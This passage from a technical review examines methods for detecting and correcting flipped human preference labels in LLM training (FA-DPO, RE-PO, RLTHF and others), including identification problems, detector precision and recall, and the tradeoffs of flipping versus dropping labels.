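| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

Under cDPO, the weight reaches zero when the model is 80% sure of a label and turns negative above that, which keeps the model from becoming more sure.

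If flips are random, the rDPO weights are right on average, even though they look too large. Suppose the model gives the truly preferred response a 70% chance, and two of every ten labels are flipped. The eight intact labels each push the model toward that response with a weight of 0.63, and the two flipped labels each push it away with a weight of 1.03. The average push toward the preferred response is 0.30, the same as DPO would apply if every label were intact. At ε = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because the labels are then pure noise.

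*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends flip rates between 5 and 20% for most real data. Other papers quote 20 to 40%, which overlaps that range only at 20%, so the literature gives developers little help in choosing a rate. cDPO and rDPO also apply the same rate to every pair. If labels for long pairs flip more often than labels for short ones, both methods correct the short pairs too much and the long ones too little.

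FA-DPO differs most from DPO when a label strongly contradicts the model (top row of the table). DPO gives such a label the most weight, while FA-DPO gives it little. Reducing the weight helps if the label is wrong, but slows the model's correction if the label is right.

### Recovering flips that researchers injected

In most of their tests of FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues reversed labels themselves. They built a second logistic model on the same family of features, used it to calculate a flip probability for each pair, and reversed every label whose probability reached 0.8. They tuned this model to reverse between 10% and 40% of the labels. In these tests, they limited the FA-DPO estimator to the two length features, intending a realistic mismatch between an error model and the true cause of errors.

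They then measured how often the trained model gave the chosen response a higher implicit reward on test pairs with the original labels. These are the results for Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback:

| Labels reversed | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
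| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

With 40% of labels reversed, DPO was barely better than guessing, while FA-DPO scored only about two points lower than it did on the original labels. Larger models showed the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B reached 78.9% accuracy with FA-DPO and 65.0% with DPO, and Mistral-7B reached 78.5% and 62.1%. The estimated flip probabilities also clearly separated the reversed labels from the others.

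The experiment shows that FA-DPO can find flips when they follow a pattern that its features can express. But the injected flips were unusually easy to find, because the researchers built them from the same family of features and flipped every label on one side of a probability threshold and none on the other. Human errors are less consistent than that. Even when the lawyers compared an excellent document with a longer, weaker one, they still got 44% of the pairs right.

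The rule also left at least 60% of the labels intact, in a recognizable part of the dataset. The language model could learn from those pairs what a better response looks like, and its scores would then contradict nearly every label in the other part. If annotators have the same bias throughout a dataset, the model has no intact part to learn from.

FA-DPO's accuracy rose when the share of reversed labels increased from 10% to 30%, although more reversed labels would normally be expected to lower it. The estimator may find a larger block of reversed labels more easily. The researchers also fitted a new flipping model for each rate, and some of those models may have produced simpler patterns than others.

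*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports less encouraging results. In its simulations, label flips depended on features with a skewed distribution, and training on the recorded labels gave DPO the wrong balance between features. The paper measures this error as the angle between the estimated and true preferences. Among methods not given the true labels, the paper's own had the smallest error, but it was only slightly better than DPO (0.566 versus 0.591). An estimator given the true labels had an error of 0.153. When 40% of the labels were flipped, no method recovered the true direction.

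Warmup was essential to FA-DPO. Xu and colleagues tested this on HH_Golden, a dataset whose chosen and rejected responses are so different that plain DPO reached 98.9% accuracy. With 20% of the labels reversed, FA-DPO scored between 96.8% and 98.6% with warmup, depending on how the researchers divided the training steps. Without warmup, it scored between 77.0% and 85.0%, about the same as DPO's 83.5%.

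### Results on the original labels

In the test closest to ordinary use, Xu and colleagues left the labels unchanged and gave FA-DPO all six features. Its accuracy on UltraFeedback was 73.1%, compared with 70.8% for the next best method, ROPO, which down-weights or discards uncertain labels. But an AI judge rated FA-DPO's responses no better than DPO's. It preferred them to responses from the model before preference training 66.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for DPO.

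The gain in accuracy doesn't show that FA-DPO found wrong labels, since nobody rechecked the ones it scored as likely to be flipped. GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback, so any errors FA-DPO did find would be GPT-4's, not a person's. The choice of test pairs may also have contributed to the gain. The training set included pairs whose quality scores differed by 0.5 or less, but the test set left them out. A method that gives close pairs less weight could do better on this test even if their labels were correct.

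The win rate is also a rough measure here. DPO's fell from 67.0% to 56.4% when the researchers reversed 20% of the labels, but it was 64.4% when they reversed 40%, even though its accuracy was then close to chance. The damage was much clearer on HH_Golden, where DPO won 26.9% of comparisons and FA-DPO won 78.6% with 40% of labels reversed.

### Estimating reliability without text features

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how reliable each annotator is instead of how error-prone each pair is. RE-PO is the new name for Latent Collective Preference Optimization, the method mentioned earlier for treating legitimate disagreement as noise. If an annotator's labels are right with probability η, and the model gives the recorded choice a probability p, then the chance that this particular label is right is

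w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

For an annotator who is right 90% of the time, w is 95% when the model gives the recorded choice a 70% chance, 50% when that chance is 10%, and about 16% when it is 2%.

The method then trains the model on both versions of each label, giving the recorded one a weight of w and its reverse a weight of 1 − w. It sets each annotator's reliability to the average w of their labels, recalculates every w with the updated model, and repeats these steps. Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximization.

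RE-PO and FA-DPO use the same formula for the recorded label, except that RE-PO writes η where FA-DPO writes 1 − ε. For η = 0.8 and p = 0.7, the net push in RE-PO is w − p = 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, as in the FA-DPO table. The methods differ only in that the error rate can depend on the annotator in RE-PO and on the pair in FA-DPO.

Many datasets don't record who supplied each label. For these datasets, Cao and colleagues use a single reliability for all labels, so only the model's own predictions can make one label more suspect than another. Any bias the model has learned from the labels will also affect which labels are judged unreliable.

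Two of the labels RE-PO rated least likely to be correct look wrong. In one example, the response was supposed to give only a number from 1 to 14 for the topic of a text about a Korean film. The chosen response gave the correct number, then continued with a long series of unrelated questions and answers. The rejected response gave the same number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated about a 4% chance that the label was correct. In the other example, the chosen response also answered correctly and then rambled, and the estimate was about 1%. The chosen response was much longer in both cases, so a simple check on the signed length difference might have flagged these labels too.

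Training with RE-PO also produced better models by AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers. Mistral-7B scored 35.5% with RE-PO, compared with 28.5% with ordinary DPO, and Llama-3-8B scored 44.1%, compared with 40.8%. With rDPO, the two models scored 28.1% and 37.3%, no better than with DPO.

Much of Mistral's seven-point gain depends on the starting value for reliability. Cao and colleagues used 0.9 in their main results. Starting from 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave win rates between 30.9% and 31.4%. Results also depended on how quickly the method updated its reliability estimates. With the two slowest settings, the model's unadjusted win rate fell slightly below DPO's.

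They also tested RE-PO on human labels from MultiPref, which records 227 annotators. Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1%, and Mistral-7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%. RE-PO rated most annotators as highly reliable and a minority as much less reliable, whichever starting value the researchers used. But nobody checked whether the low-rated annotators made more mistakes. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreements they sampled from MultiPref to taste or ambiguous prompts, so some of these annotators may have wanted something different than the majority did.

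### Three explanations for one rate

Suppose that in a large group of similar pairs, annotators record a preference for response A 62% of the time. At least three combinations of preference and error fit this exactly:

| True preference for A (p) | Flip probability (ε) | Recorded preference for A | A's lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0 | 62% | 0.49 |
| 70% | 20% | 62% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 30% | 62% | 1.39 |

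Statisticians call this an identification problem. As with quality and style earlier, more labels of the same kind wouldn't help us tell which row is correct. Yet in the first row no label needs correcting, while in the third, annotators intended the opposite of almost a third of the recorded labels, and A's lead in score is almost three times as large.

Ordinary DPO always arrives at the first row. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that DPO's best-fitting lead for one response over the other is log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the rate at which the recorded labels prefer that response. If the true preference rate differs from q, DPO learns the wrong lead no matter how much data it has.

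Making ε depend on features narrows the possibilities but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose annotators record the more popular response in 70% of short pairs and 62% of long ones. The true preference could be 70% in both groups, with a flip probability of 20% only in the long pairs. Or there may be no flips, and the responses in long pairs may be closer in quality. FA-DPO gets p from a language model that reads the whole text, so p can vary with length just as ε can.

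In a fourth solution, only 30% of annotators truly prefer A and 80% of labels flip, which again gives a recorded rate of 62%. Replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε never changes the predicted labels, so each explanation has a counterpart in which people prefer the other response and most labels are reversed.

### What the theorems take for granted

Xu and colleagues prove two theorems about FA-DPO, but these don't rule out this problem, because each assumes that the other part of the method is already correct. The first shows that if the flip probabilities are correct and none is exactly 0.5, training the language model on flipped labels with the FA-DPO loss leads to the same preferences as training it on clean labels with the DPO loss. The second shows that the regression weights converge to the correct ones if the language model's preferences are already correct and the features vary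 enough to separate their effects.

A developer could use one theorem to find p if ε were known, and the other to find ε if p were known, but someone starting from recorded labels knows neither. The theorems don't show that starting with wrong estimates of both and alternately updating them leads to the correct values.

The main theorem in *RE-PO* has a similar condition. It shows that each annotator's estimated reliability converges to the true value if the model's preferences perfectly match the true ones. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is idealized, and that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to treat wrong labels as reliable. When they added artificial noise to copies of UltraFeedback, the estimates closely followed the annotators' true reliability, though they defined true reliability as agreement with GPT-4o's labels.

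In the 62% example, an error in p causes an error in the estimate of ε. Suppose the second row is true, so that p is 70% and ε is 20%. If warmup continues until the model fits the recorded rate of 62%, the best estimate of ε is zero, and the method finds no flips. If the model is overconfident and gives A an 80% chance, the best estimate of ε is 30%, and the method finds too many. Stopping warmup at the right moment might produce the correct estimate, but we can't tell from the recorded labels when that is.

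### Separating preferences from mistakes in general

The same problem arises whenever someone tries to infer what people want from what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which represents how they turn those wants into actions, including their biases and failures. An observer sees the actions but neither the reward function nor the planner.

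Any reward function is provably compatible with any behavior, given a suitable planner. The proof assumes the observer can already predict the person's behavior perfectly, so more observation wouldn't help. An observer who picks the wrong reward function may serve the person very badly.

One natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and planner together. They find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

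- The person wants exactly what they do and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do and fails every time.
- The person wants nothing in particular and would behave the same way whatever they wanted.

The first of these corresponds to the row with no flips. They also show that any sensible explanation has a counterpart of about the same complexity, with the opposite wants and the opposite planner. The reversed solution to the 62% example has the same structure.

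These results depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity, because the sensible explanation could be the shortest in a sufficiently contrived language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are always more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a full account of human bias needs a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

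The result applies to an observer who assumes nothing about how people make mistakes. FA-DPO and RE-PO do make assumptions, for instance that a flip is equally likely in either direction, which lets them produce an answer. But no one can confirm these assumptions from the labels alone.

### Breaking the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider the problem hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong. These judgments often agree, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions of this kind would let an observer infer the rest from enough data.

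We can modestly assume that annotators record their true preference more often than not. This keeps ε below 0.5 and rules out the mirror images. RE-PO starts with this assumption by setting every annotator's initial reliability between 0.5 and 1. FA-DPO doesn't assume this, and Xu and colleagues present the method's ability to reverse a label when ε exceeds 0.5 as an advantage. However, the assumption alone isn't enough to determine which of the three rows in the table is correct.

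Having several people label the same pairs provides more information. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses conflicting judgments of the same comparisons to estimate each annotator's reliability along with an underlying preference. Suppose three annotators judge many pairs. The first and second agree on 74%, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. If every pair has a right answer and the annotators' errors are independent, their accuracy rates must be either 90%, 80% and 70% or 10%, 20% and 30%. Assuming that annotators are usually right rules out the second set.

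Independence is a strong assumption, though, because any mistakes the annotators share will make them look more accurate than they are.

A developer who collects a sample of trusted labels can rely less on assumptions about annotators. In the 62% example, careful people could judge a random sample of the pairs again under good conditions. They should choose A about 62% of the time if the first row is true, 70% if the second is true, and 80% if the third is true. If they chose A in 70% of 400 judgments, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. The flip probability would then be between roughly 11% and 26%, which excludes the first and third rows. With only 100 judgments, the margin would be about 9 points, too wide to exclude the first row.

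*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* also relies on trusted data, since its results come from settings tuned on clean validation labels. The trusted sample needs to cover each kind of pair the error model is supposed to distinguish. For example, a developer would need enough trusted labels for both short and long pairs to find out whether flipped labels become more common with length.

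Which errors the sample can reveal depends on who supplies the trusted labels. Careful annotators with no special knowledge would mainly expose slips, while someone who looked up the facts would also expose systematic mistakes.

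## How well do error detectors work on real human labels?

A flip probability becomes an error detector once a developer picks a threshold and treats every label with a higher flip probability as suspect. The developer needs to know how many of the flagged labels are wrong and how many wrong labels the detector missed. Published tests on human preference labels rarely measure either number. Most show instead that a language model improved after training on the cleaned data, which is much weaker evidence about the labels.

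### Precision, recall and base rate

Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that the detector flags. The base rate is the share of all labels that are wrong. All three depend on the reference standard.

A low base rate can ruin the precision of a decent detector. Suppose a detector flags 70% of wrong labels and 20% of right ones. For every 1,000 labels, the results would be:

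| Base rate | Wrong labels flagged | Right labels flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 | 196 | 7% |
| 10% | 70 | 180 | 28% |
| 20% | 140 | 160 | 47% |
| 33% | 231 | 134 | 63% |

The base rate in the top row is close to the share of clinicians' choices that contradicted their own accuracy ratings, and the one in the bottom row is close to the lawyers' error rate in JudgmentBench. The same detector would be fairly useful on the lawyers' labels, but on the clinicians' labels 14 of every 15 flags would be false alarms. Developers rarely know which row applies to their labels. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, a 2026 conference paper, states that real datasets contain up to 40% errors. A developer who took 40% as the base rate would expect a precision of 70%.

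### Three ways to test a detector

Researchers can reverse some labels themselves and count how many the detector finds, as Xu and colleagues did for FA-DPO. This gives exact figures for the injected flips, but it treats all the original labels as correct. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are already wrong and researchers reverse a random 200. About 40 of the reversals turn a wrong label into a right one, leaving 320 wrong labels, half of them original errors. A perfect detector would flag those 320, but scored against the list of injected flips, it would have a precision of only 50% and a recall of 80%. Random flips also resemble slips far more than systematic mistakes, so a detector that finds them may still miss a bias that most annotators share.

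A more direct test is to have experts judge the pairs again, or to compare the labels with verified answers. The experts need to check unflagged labels too, because otherwise they can't estimate recall, the share of all errors that the detector flags. Suppose a detector flags 2,500 of 10,000 labels. Experts find 100 errors in 200 flagged labels and 20 errors in 200 unflagged ones. Precision is then about 50%. The full dataset should contain roughly 1,250 flagged errors and 750 unflagged ones, so recall is about 63%.

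Rechecking has its own difficulties. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes building a large preference dataset, for which annotators verified pairs with the help of search engines and several AI models and discarded any pair they couldn't decide. This is sensible for building a dataset, but in a test of a detector, the AI models' biases might influence the annotators, and discarding hard pairs would make the detector look better than it is. Comparison with experts is also least informative on close calls. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) estimates how well such comparison reveals the quality of an annotator's work, and finds more misjudgments on a dataset where most preferences are split nearly evenly.

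The third test is to train one model on the original data and another on the cleaned data, then compare them. A developer cares about the final model, so this is a reasonable way to choose a cleaning method. But it doesn't count errors, so it can't measure precision or recall.

### Agreement among reward models

A single reward model's margin depends partly on chance, such as the order of its training data. To reduce this effect, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF in different random orders and averaged their margins. The average favored the rejected response in about 25% of pairs, even though all ten models had been trained on those labels.

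Some of these labels look plainly wrong. When a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, the annotator chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of advice, and the average margin was −5.86. Other pairs were nearly tied. For example, a user who wanted a running routine got two versions of the same follow-up question, with a margin of 0.0027.

To test whether the margins were related to label quality, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a validation set, sorted the pairs by margin and split them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16.4% of pairs in the group with the lowest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and 95.6% in the group with the highest. If GPT-4's labels are treated as correct, flagging only the lowest group gives a precision of about 84%. Flagging every pair with a negative margin would be less precise, because many of those margins are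 close to zero, where GPT-4 disagreed with the human label only about 46% of the time.

The reference standard is the weak point because GPT-4 and the reward models might share a preference that the annotators lacked, or one of the annotators' biases. Averaging ten models trained on the same labels doesn't remove a bias that runs through the whole dataset, and neither does splitting the data.

Wang and colleagues also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest margins did worse than guessing on the validation set, and reversing the labels in those tenths improved the models. They take this to confirm that the labels were noisy, but a shared bias would produce the same result. If most annotators favored long answers, the average margin would be higher when the chosen answer was longer, and the lowest tenths would include labels from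 careful annotators who chose a better, shorter answer. A model trained on those labels would do badly on a validation set with the same bias toward length, and reversing the labels would improve its score.

In their final comparison, Wang and colleagues used three validation sets: one with the original human labels, one with GPT-4's labels, and one with only the pairs on which the two agreed. Models trained on corrected labels were steadier and did better overall, but models trained without correction did better on the original human labels, which they attribute to overfitting to noise. Another possible explanation is that correction removed some of what people actually preferred, and the results don't distinguish between the two.

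Newer methods still rely on margins. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses the margin between the model in training and its reference copy to sort labels as correct, flipped or tied. A separate category for ties makes sense because a margin near zero gives little reason to correct a label.

### Differences in perplexity

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, averaged over its word pieces. In 2024, Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, proposed flagging a label when the chosen response has much higher perplexity than the rejected one. Before preference training, a model's perplexities don't separate right labels from flipped ones, so their method starts with a few trusted labels:

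1. Train a language model on about 50 pairs with trusted labels.
2. For each remaining pair, subtract the log-perplexity of the rejected response from that of the chosen one.
3. Fit two bell curves to these differences, one for right labels and one for flipped labels. The curves have the same width and mirror each other around zero.
4. Train the model further on the most extreme pairs, after reversing the ones that look flipped, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
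5. Reverse every label on the flipped side of the point where the curves cross.

Kong and colleagues tested this on labels they had flipped at random. With 40% of the HH_Golden labels flipped, a Llama 2 model trained with DPO reached 53.2% accuracy on the test pairs. Correction raised this to 94.9%, compared with 90.5% for rDPO. In a separate test, accuracy was 81.4% with 10 trusted pairs and 95.4% with 50. On OASST1, a harder conversation dataset, correction raised a smaller model's accuracy from 52.4% to 68.5%.

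The trusted pairs provide outside information that the recorded labels lack, which is an advantage over methods that use none. However, the mirrored curves suit random flips much better than human errors. Reversing a label only changes the sign of its perplexity difference, so randomly flipped labels must form a mirror image of the rest. Human errors may be concentrated among close pairs, or pairs where the worse response is longer. Their curve could then have a different center and width, which would put the crossing point in the wrong place.

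### RLTHF and its corrected ground truth

RLTHF, short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, uses a detector to decide which labels people should check. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, begin with labels from GPT-4o, so the detector is looking for an AI's errors:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair according to written criteria.
2. A reward model trained on those labels ranks the pairs by margin.
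3. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative margins, and people label the pairs ranked just above them.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times to give it more weight, and on the AI labels with high margins.
5. After several rounds, the last reward model relabels the whole dataset.

On HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for only 6% of the data. On TL;DR, the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues used, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. In a version with no human labels, five rounds raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.7%, so the reward model could not correct its own errors without new information.

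These figures are less impressive because a model changed many of the paper's human labels. The researchers worried that errors in the original labels would unfairly penalize their method, so they trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed each one where the model scored the rejected response higher than the preferred one. This reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They used the resulting labels as the ground truth in every experiment.

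If they reversed every label with a negative margin, as their description implies, the ground truth is simply whichever response that reward model scored higher. It can't contain a single case in which the annotator was right and the reward model wrong. The "human annotations" in step 3 came from the same labels, and nobody looked at the pairs again. The 89.6% therefore measures how well one reward model can reproduce another's choices, which is an easier task than predicting what people chose. (Oprea and Bâra's reward model matched 72% of the original HH-RLHF labels.)

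To justify the reversals, the researchers trained language models with DPO on both versions of the labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each model's responses with those of the model before preference training. These are the win rates, along with those for GPT-4o's labels and RLTHF's:

| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
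| Human labels after reversal | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| RLTHF's labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |

In its comparison, the paper uses the win rates in the third row for the baseline it calls "Human". When it claims that RLTHF beats full human annotation, it is therefore comparing RLTHF with labels that a reward model had already edited. RLTHF also beats the original labels.

With about 4,000 test prompts for each dataset, two win rates need to differ by roughly 2 points to rule out chance. The 4.7-point gain on HH-RLHF is large enough, but the 0.8-point gain on TL;DR is not. The paper reports no error bars or repeated training runs for either comparison.

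### Why a better model doesn't prove the labels were wrong

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the reversals corrected more labels than they made wrong. The model's improvement, even if real, doesn't show this, because some labeling errors do more harm than others. Suppose that of 1,000 reversals, 400 correct a wrong label where the quality gap is 2, and 600 reverse a correct label where the gap is 0.5. The corrections recover 800 points of quality and the new errors lose 300, so the model could well improve even though 60% of the reversals were mistakes.

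Consistency may also help by itself. The original labels came from many people with different tastes, while the reversed set follows a single reward model. DPO can learn a consistent pattern more easily, even when it comes from reversing labels that people had good reasons to choose. HH-RLHF has another source of conflict because it combines two tasks, one where annotators chose the more helpful response and one where they chose the less harmful response. A reward model trained on both might reverse a correct label from one task because it conflicts with what annotators usually chose in the other.

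The win rate also depends on the judge's prompt, which asked Claude to prefer responses that were helpful, harmless and as concise as possible. If reversing labels brought them closer to that preference, the win rate would rise even where the original annotators had correctly followed their own instructions.

*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports a similar result on a smaller scale. Its automatic scores agreed with the human labels on about 68% of 5,200 pairs. Where the two disagreed, training on the scores worked better than training on the human labels. The paper concludes only that the scores are a reliable training signal, which is a safer claim than saying the human labels were wrong.

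### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 methods on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset that people and AI models labeled together. The methods find suspect data in four main ways:

- **An AI judge:** GPT-4o scores both responses, and the method flags the label if the rejected one scores higher.
- **Reward models trained on the dataset:** Following Wang and colleagues, eight models average their margins, and the method flags the lowest 10 to 40%.
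- **Public reward models:** Six existing models score each pair. One version flags a label when most of them favor the rejected response, and another only when all six do.
- **Rules about the text:** Some methods keep only complex or varied prompts. Others measure how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response.

Most of the detectors came in two versions, one that drops the flagged pairs and one that reverses their labels. Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and had a separate reward model score its responses. These are the average scores for some of the methods:

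| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, drop | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Eight models trained on the dataset, drop | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Most of six public models, drop | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six public models, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six public models, drop | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
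| Keep complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Dropping the pairs flagged by most of the public models gave the highest score on all four datasets, and a different method came second each time. Dropping was better than reversing in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons. Yeh and Li suggest this is because reversing a label can't fix a bad prompt, and some flagged labels are correct anyway. Of the 50 flagged pairs they inspected from HelpSteer2, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any data about them. This inspection was the closest they came to measuring precision, but they don't report how many of the 50 labels were correct.

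They also had GPT-4o compare responses from models trained on cleaned and uncleaned data, using 200 prompts. The measure was a win-or-tie rate, which makes cleaning look better than it is because ties count in favor of the cleaned version. If two equally good models tied on 20% of prompts, each would have a rate of 60%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had rates of at least 58%, but only three raised the average score from the reward model.

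Yeh and Li tested how consistently two leading methods worked across eight training algorithms, including DPO. Dropping pairs by majority vote raised the average score in 30 of 32 comparisons, and keeping complex prompts raised it in 25. Across five base models, the majority vote helped in 15 of 20 comparisons, while keeping complex prompts helped in only 10. The majority vote helped all five models on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but only three on UltraFeedback and two on HelpSteer2.

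The scores in the table are only loosely connected to wrong labels. One method keeps complex prompts without using the labels at all. It reduced HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 training pairs, to about 6,000 prompts, and the score still rose from 6.00 to 6.72. That improvement can't be evidence that the discarded labels were wrong.

The results on PKU-SafeRLHF are also puzzling. Dropping the labels that most of the six public models reject raised the score from 6.32 to 8.48, but dropping only the labels that all six reject cut it to 3.27. The labels in this smaller set are presumably more likely to be wrong, so if the score mainly reflected how many wrong labels remained, dropping either set should have helped. Training may be unstable on this dataset, or the pairs may affect the model in ways unrelated to whether their labels are right.

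Yeh and Li report that dropping 20 to 30% of the data worked best, and say this matches the known amount of noise in HH-RLHF. They cite Wang and colleagues, whose 25% is the share of labels that conflicted with reward models' scores; nobody verified that those labels were wrong. The amount that gave the best average score also varied from 10 to 40% between datasets and methods.

### Has anyone predicted verified human errors?

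Yeh and Li acknowledge that "there is no ground truth" for the correctness of preference data, and that their benchmark therefore can't measure recall or the false alarm rate. They propose building a dataset with partly verified labels. This is possible in principle, since some questions have verified answers and researchers can construct pairs with a known order of quality.

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that uses length or style to predict verified errors in human labels on held-out pairs, so there are no precision or recall figures to report for such a detector.

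JudgmentBench's data give a rough estimate of how well the simplest rule, flagging every label that favors the shorter document, would detect errors. If a label counts as wrong when it contradicts the intended order of quality, the rule's precision and recall would both be about 98% or higher on the 1,530 original comparisons. On the 300 comparisons in which the researchers made the weaker document longer, both would be zero, because every label the rule flagged would be right.

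## Should a suspect label be flipped, dropped or checked again?

Suppose 250 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a detector flags 300 labels, 150 of them wrong. A developer can leave the flagged labels alone, flip them, drop those pairs from the dataset, or pay someone to judge the pairs again. The table shows how many wrong labels remain under each option, assuming the person who rechecks them is right 90% of the time. It also covers a weaker and a stronger detector that flag 300 labels each.

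| Response | 30% precision | 50% precision | 70% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
| Flip | 370 of 1,000 (37%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) |
| Drop | 160 of 700 (23%) | 100 of 700 (14%) | 40 of 700 (6%) |
| Check again | 190 of 1,000 (19%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) | 70 of 1,000 (7%) |

At 50% precision, flipping corrects 150 labels and spoils 150 others, so the developer has as many errors as before, only in different pairs.

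### When flipping helps

If a detector flags n labels with precision π, flipping them corrects πn wrong labels and makes (1 − π)n correct labels wrong. This reduces the number of wrong labels by (2π − 1)n, so flipping helps only when π is above one half, and recall affects only the size of the gain.

The rule applies to each group of flagged labels as well as to the total. Suppose 150 of the 300 flagged labels each have an 80% chance of being wrong and the other 150 each have a 40% chance. Flipping all of them removes a net 60 errors on average, but flipping only the first group removes 90. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues apply this logic in RLTHF by flipping only the labels with the most negative reward margins and sending the next most negative to people. To set the cutoff, they find the positive margin where the ranked curve bends sharply and use the negative of that value. They call such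 points rough estimates, and the method doesn't guarantee that more than half of the labels at the cutoff are wrong.

With language models, the share of flagged labels that are actually wrong can easily be less than half. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO) reports a test in which researchers randomly reversed 10 to 30% of about 20,000 UltraFeedback labels. The method flagged roughly 30% of the reversed labels and 11 to 13% of the intact ones. With 10% reversed, flipping every flagged label would correct about 30 labels per 1,000 but make about 100 correct ones wrong, raising the number of wrong labels from 100 to about 170. With 30% reversed, flipping would barely change the number of wrong labels.

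Better models would not entirely solve this. Imagine a model that knows exactly how strongly annotators prefer one response, and let d be that response's lead in score. A label for the other response may be a genuine minority choice, which has a chance of 1 / (1 + e^d), or the result of a flip. If a share ε of all labels are flipped, a flip is the likelier explanation only when

d > ln((1 − ε) / ε)

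If 10% of labels were wrongly flipped, switching a label is justified only when the other response leads by more than 2.2, meaning that more than 90% of annotators would choose it. If 30% were flipped, the lead must exceed 0.85, meaning that more than about 70% would choose it. When the two responses are close, even this ideal model should keep the label.

### What dropping costs

Dropping reduces the share of wrong labels whenever precision is higher than the base rate, which is 25% in the table. A detector can therefore be too weak for flipping but good enough for dropping. This may partly explain why dropping usually beat flipping in Yeh and Li's comparison of cleaning methods.

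Dropping suspect labels also removes some that are right. At 70% precision, dropping leaves 660 right labels and flipping leaves 870, although dropping leaves a lower share of errors. *PLC-DPO* argues against dropping because a reversed pair is still informative once the model recognizes the reversal.

Developers with plenty of data may not miss the pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a starting set brought almost no improvement, while training on 290,000 curated pairs was enough to beat the best earlier open reward model. (The curation involved more than removing wrong labels.)

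Dropping flagged pairs does more harm when they are concentrated in one category. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 pairs are about programming, and they account for 150 of the 300 flagged labels because annotators find code hard to judge. Dropping the flagged pairs cuts programming from 20% of the dataset to 7%. The overall error rate still falls to 14%, but the model has only 50 programming pairs from which to learn what good code looks like. Comparing the mix of topics, lengths and difficulty before and after dropping would reveal this loss, which the error rate doesn't measure.

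### Soft labels and down-weighting

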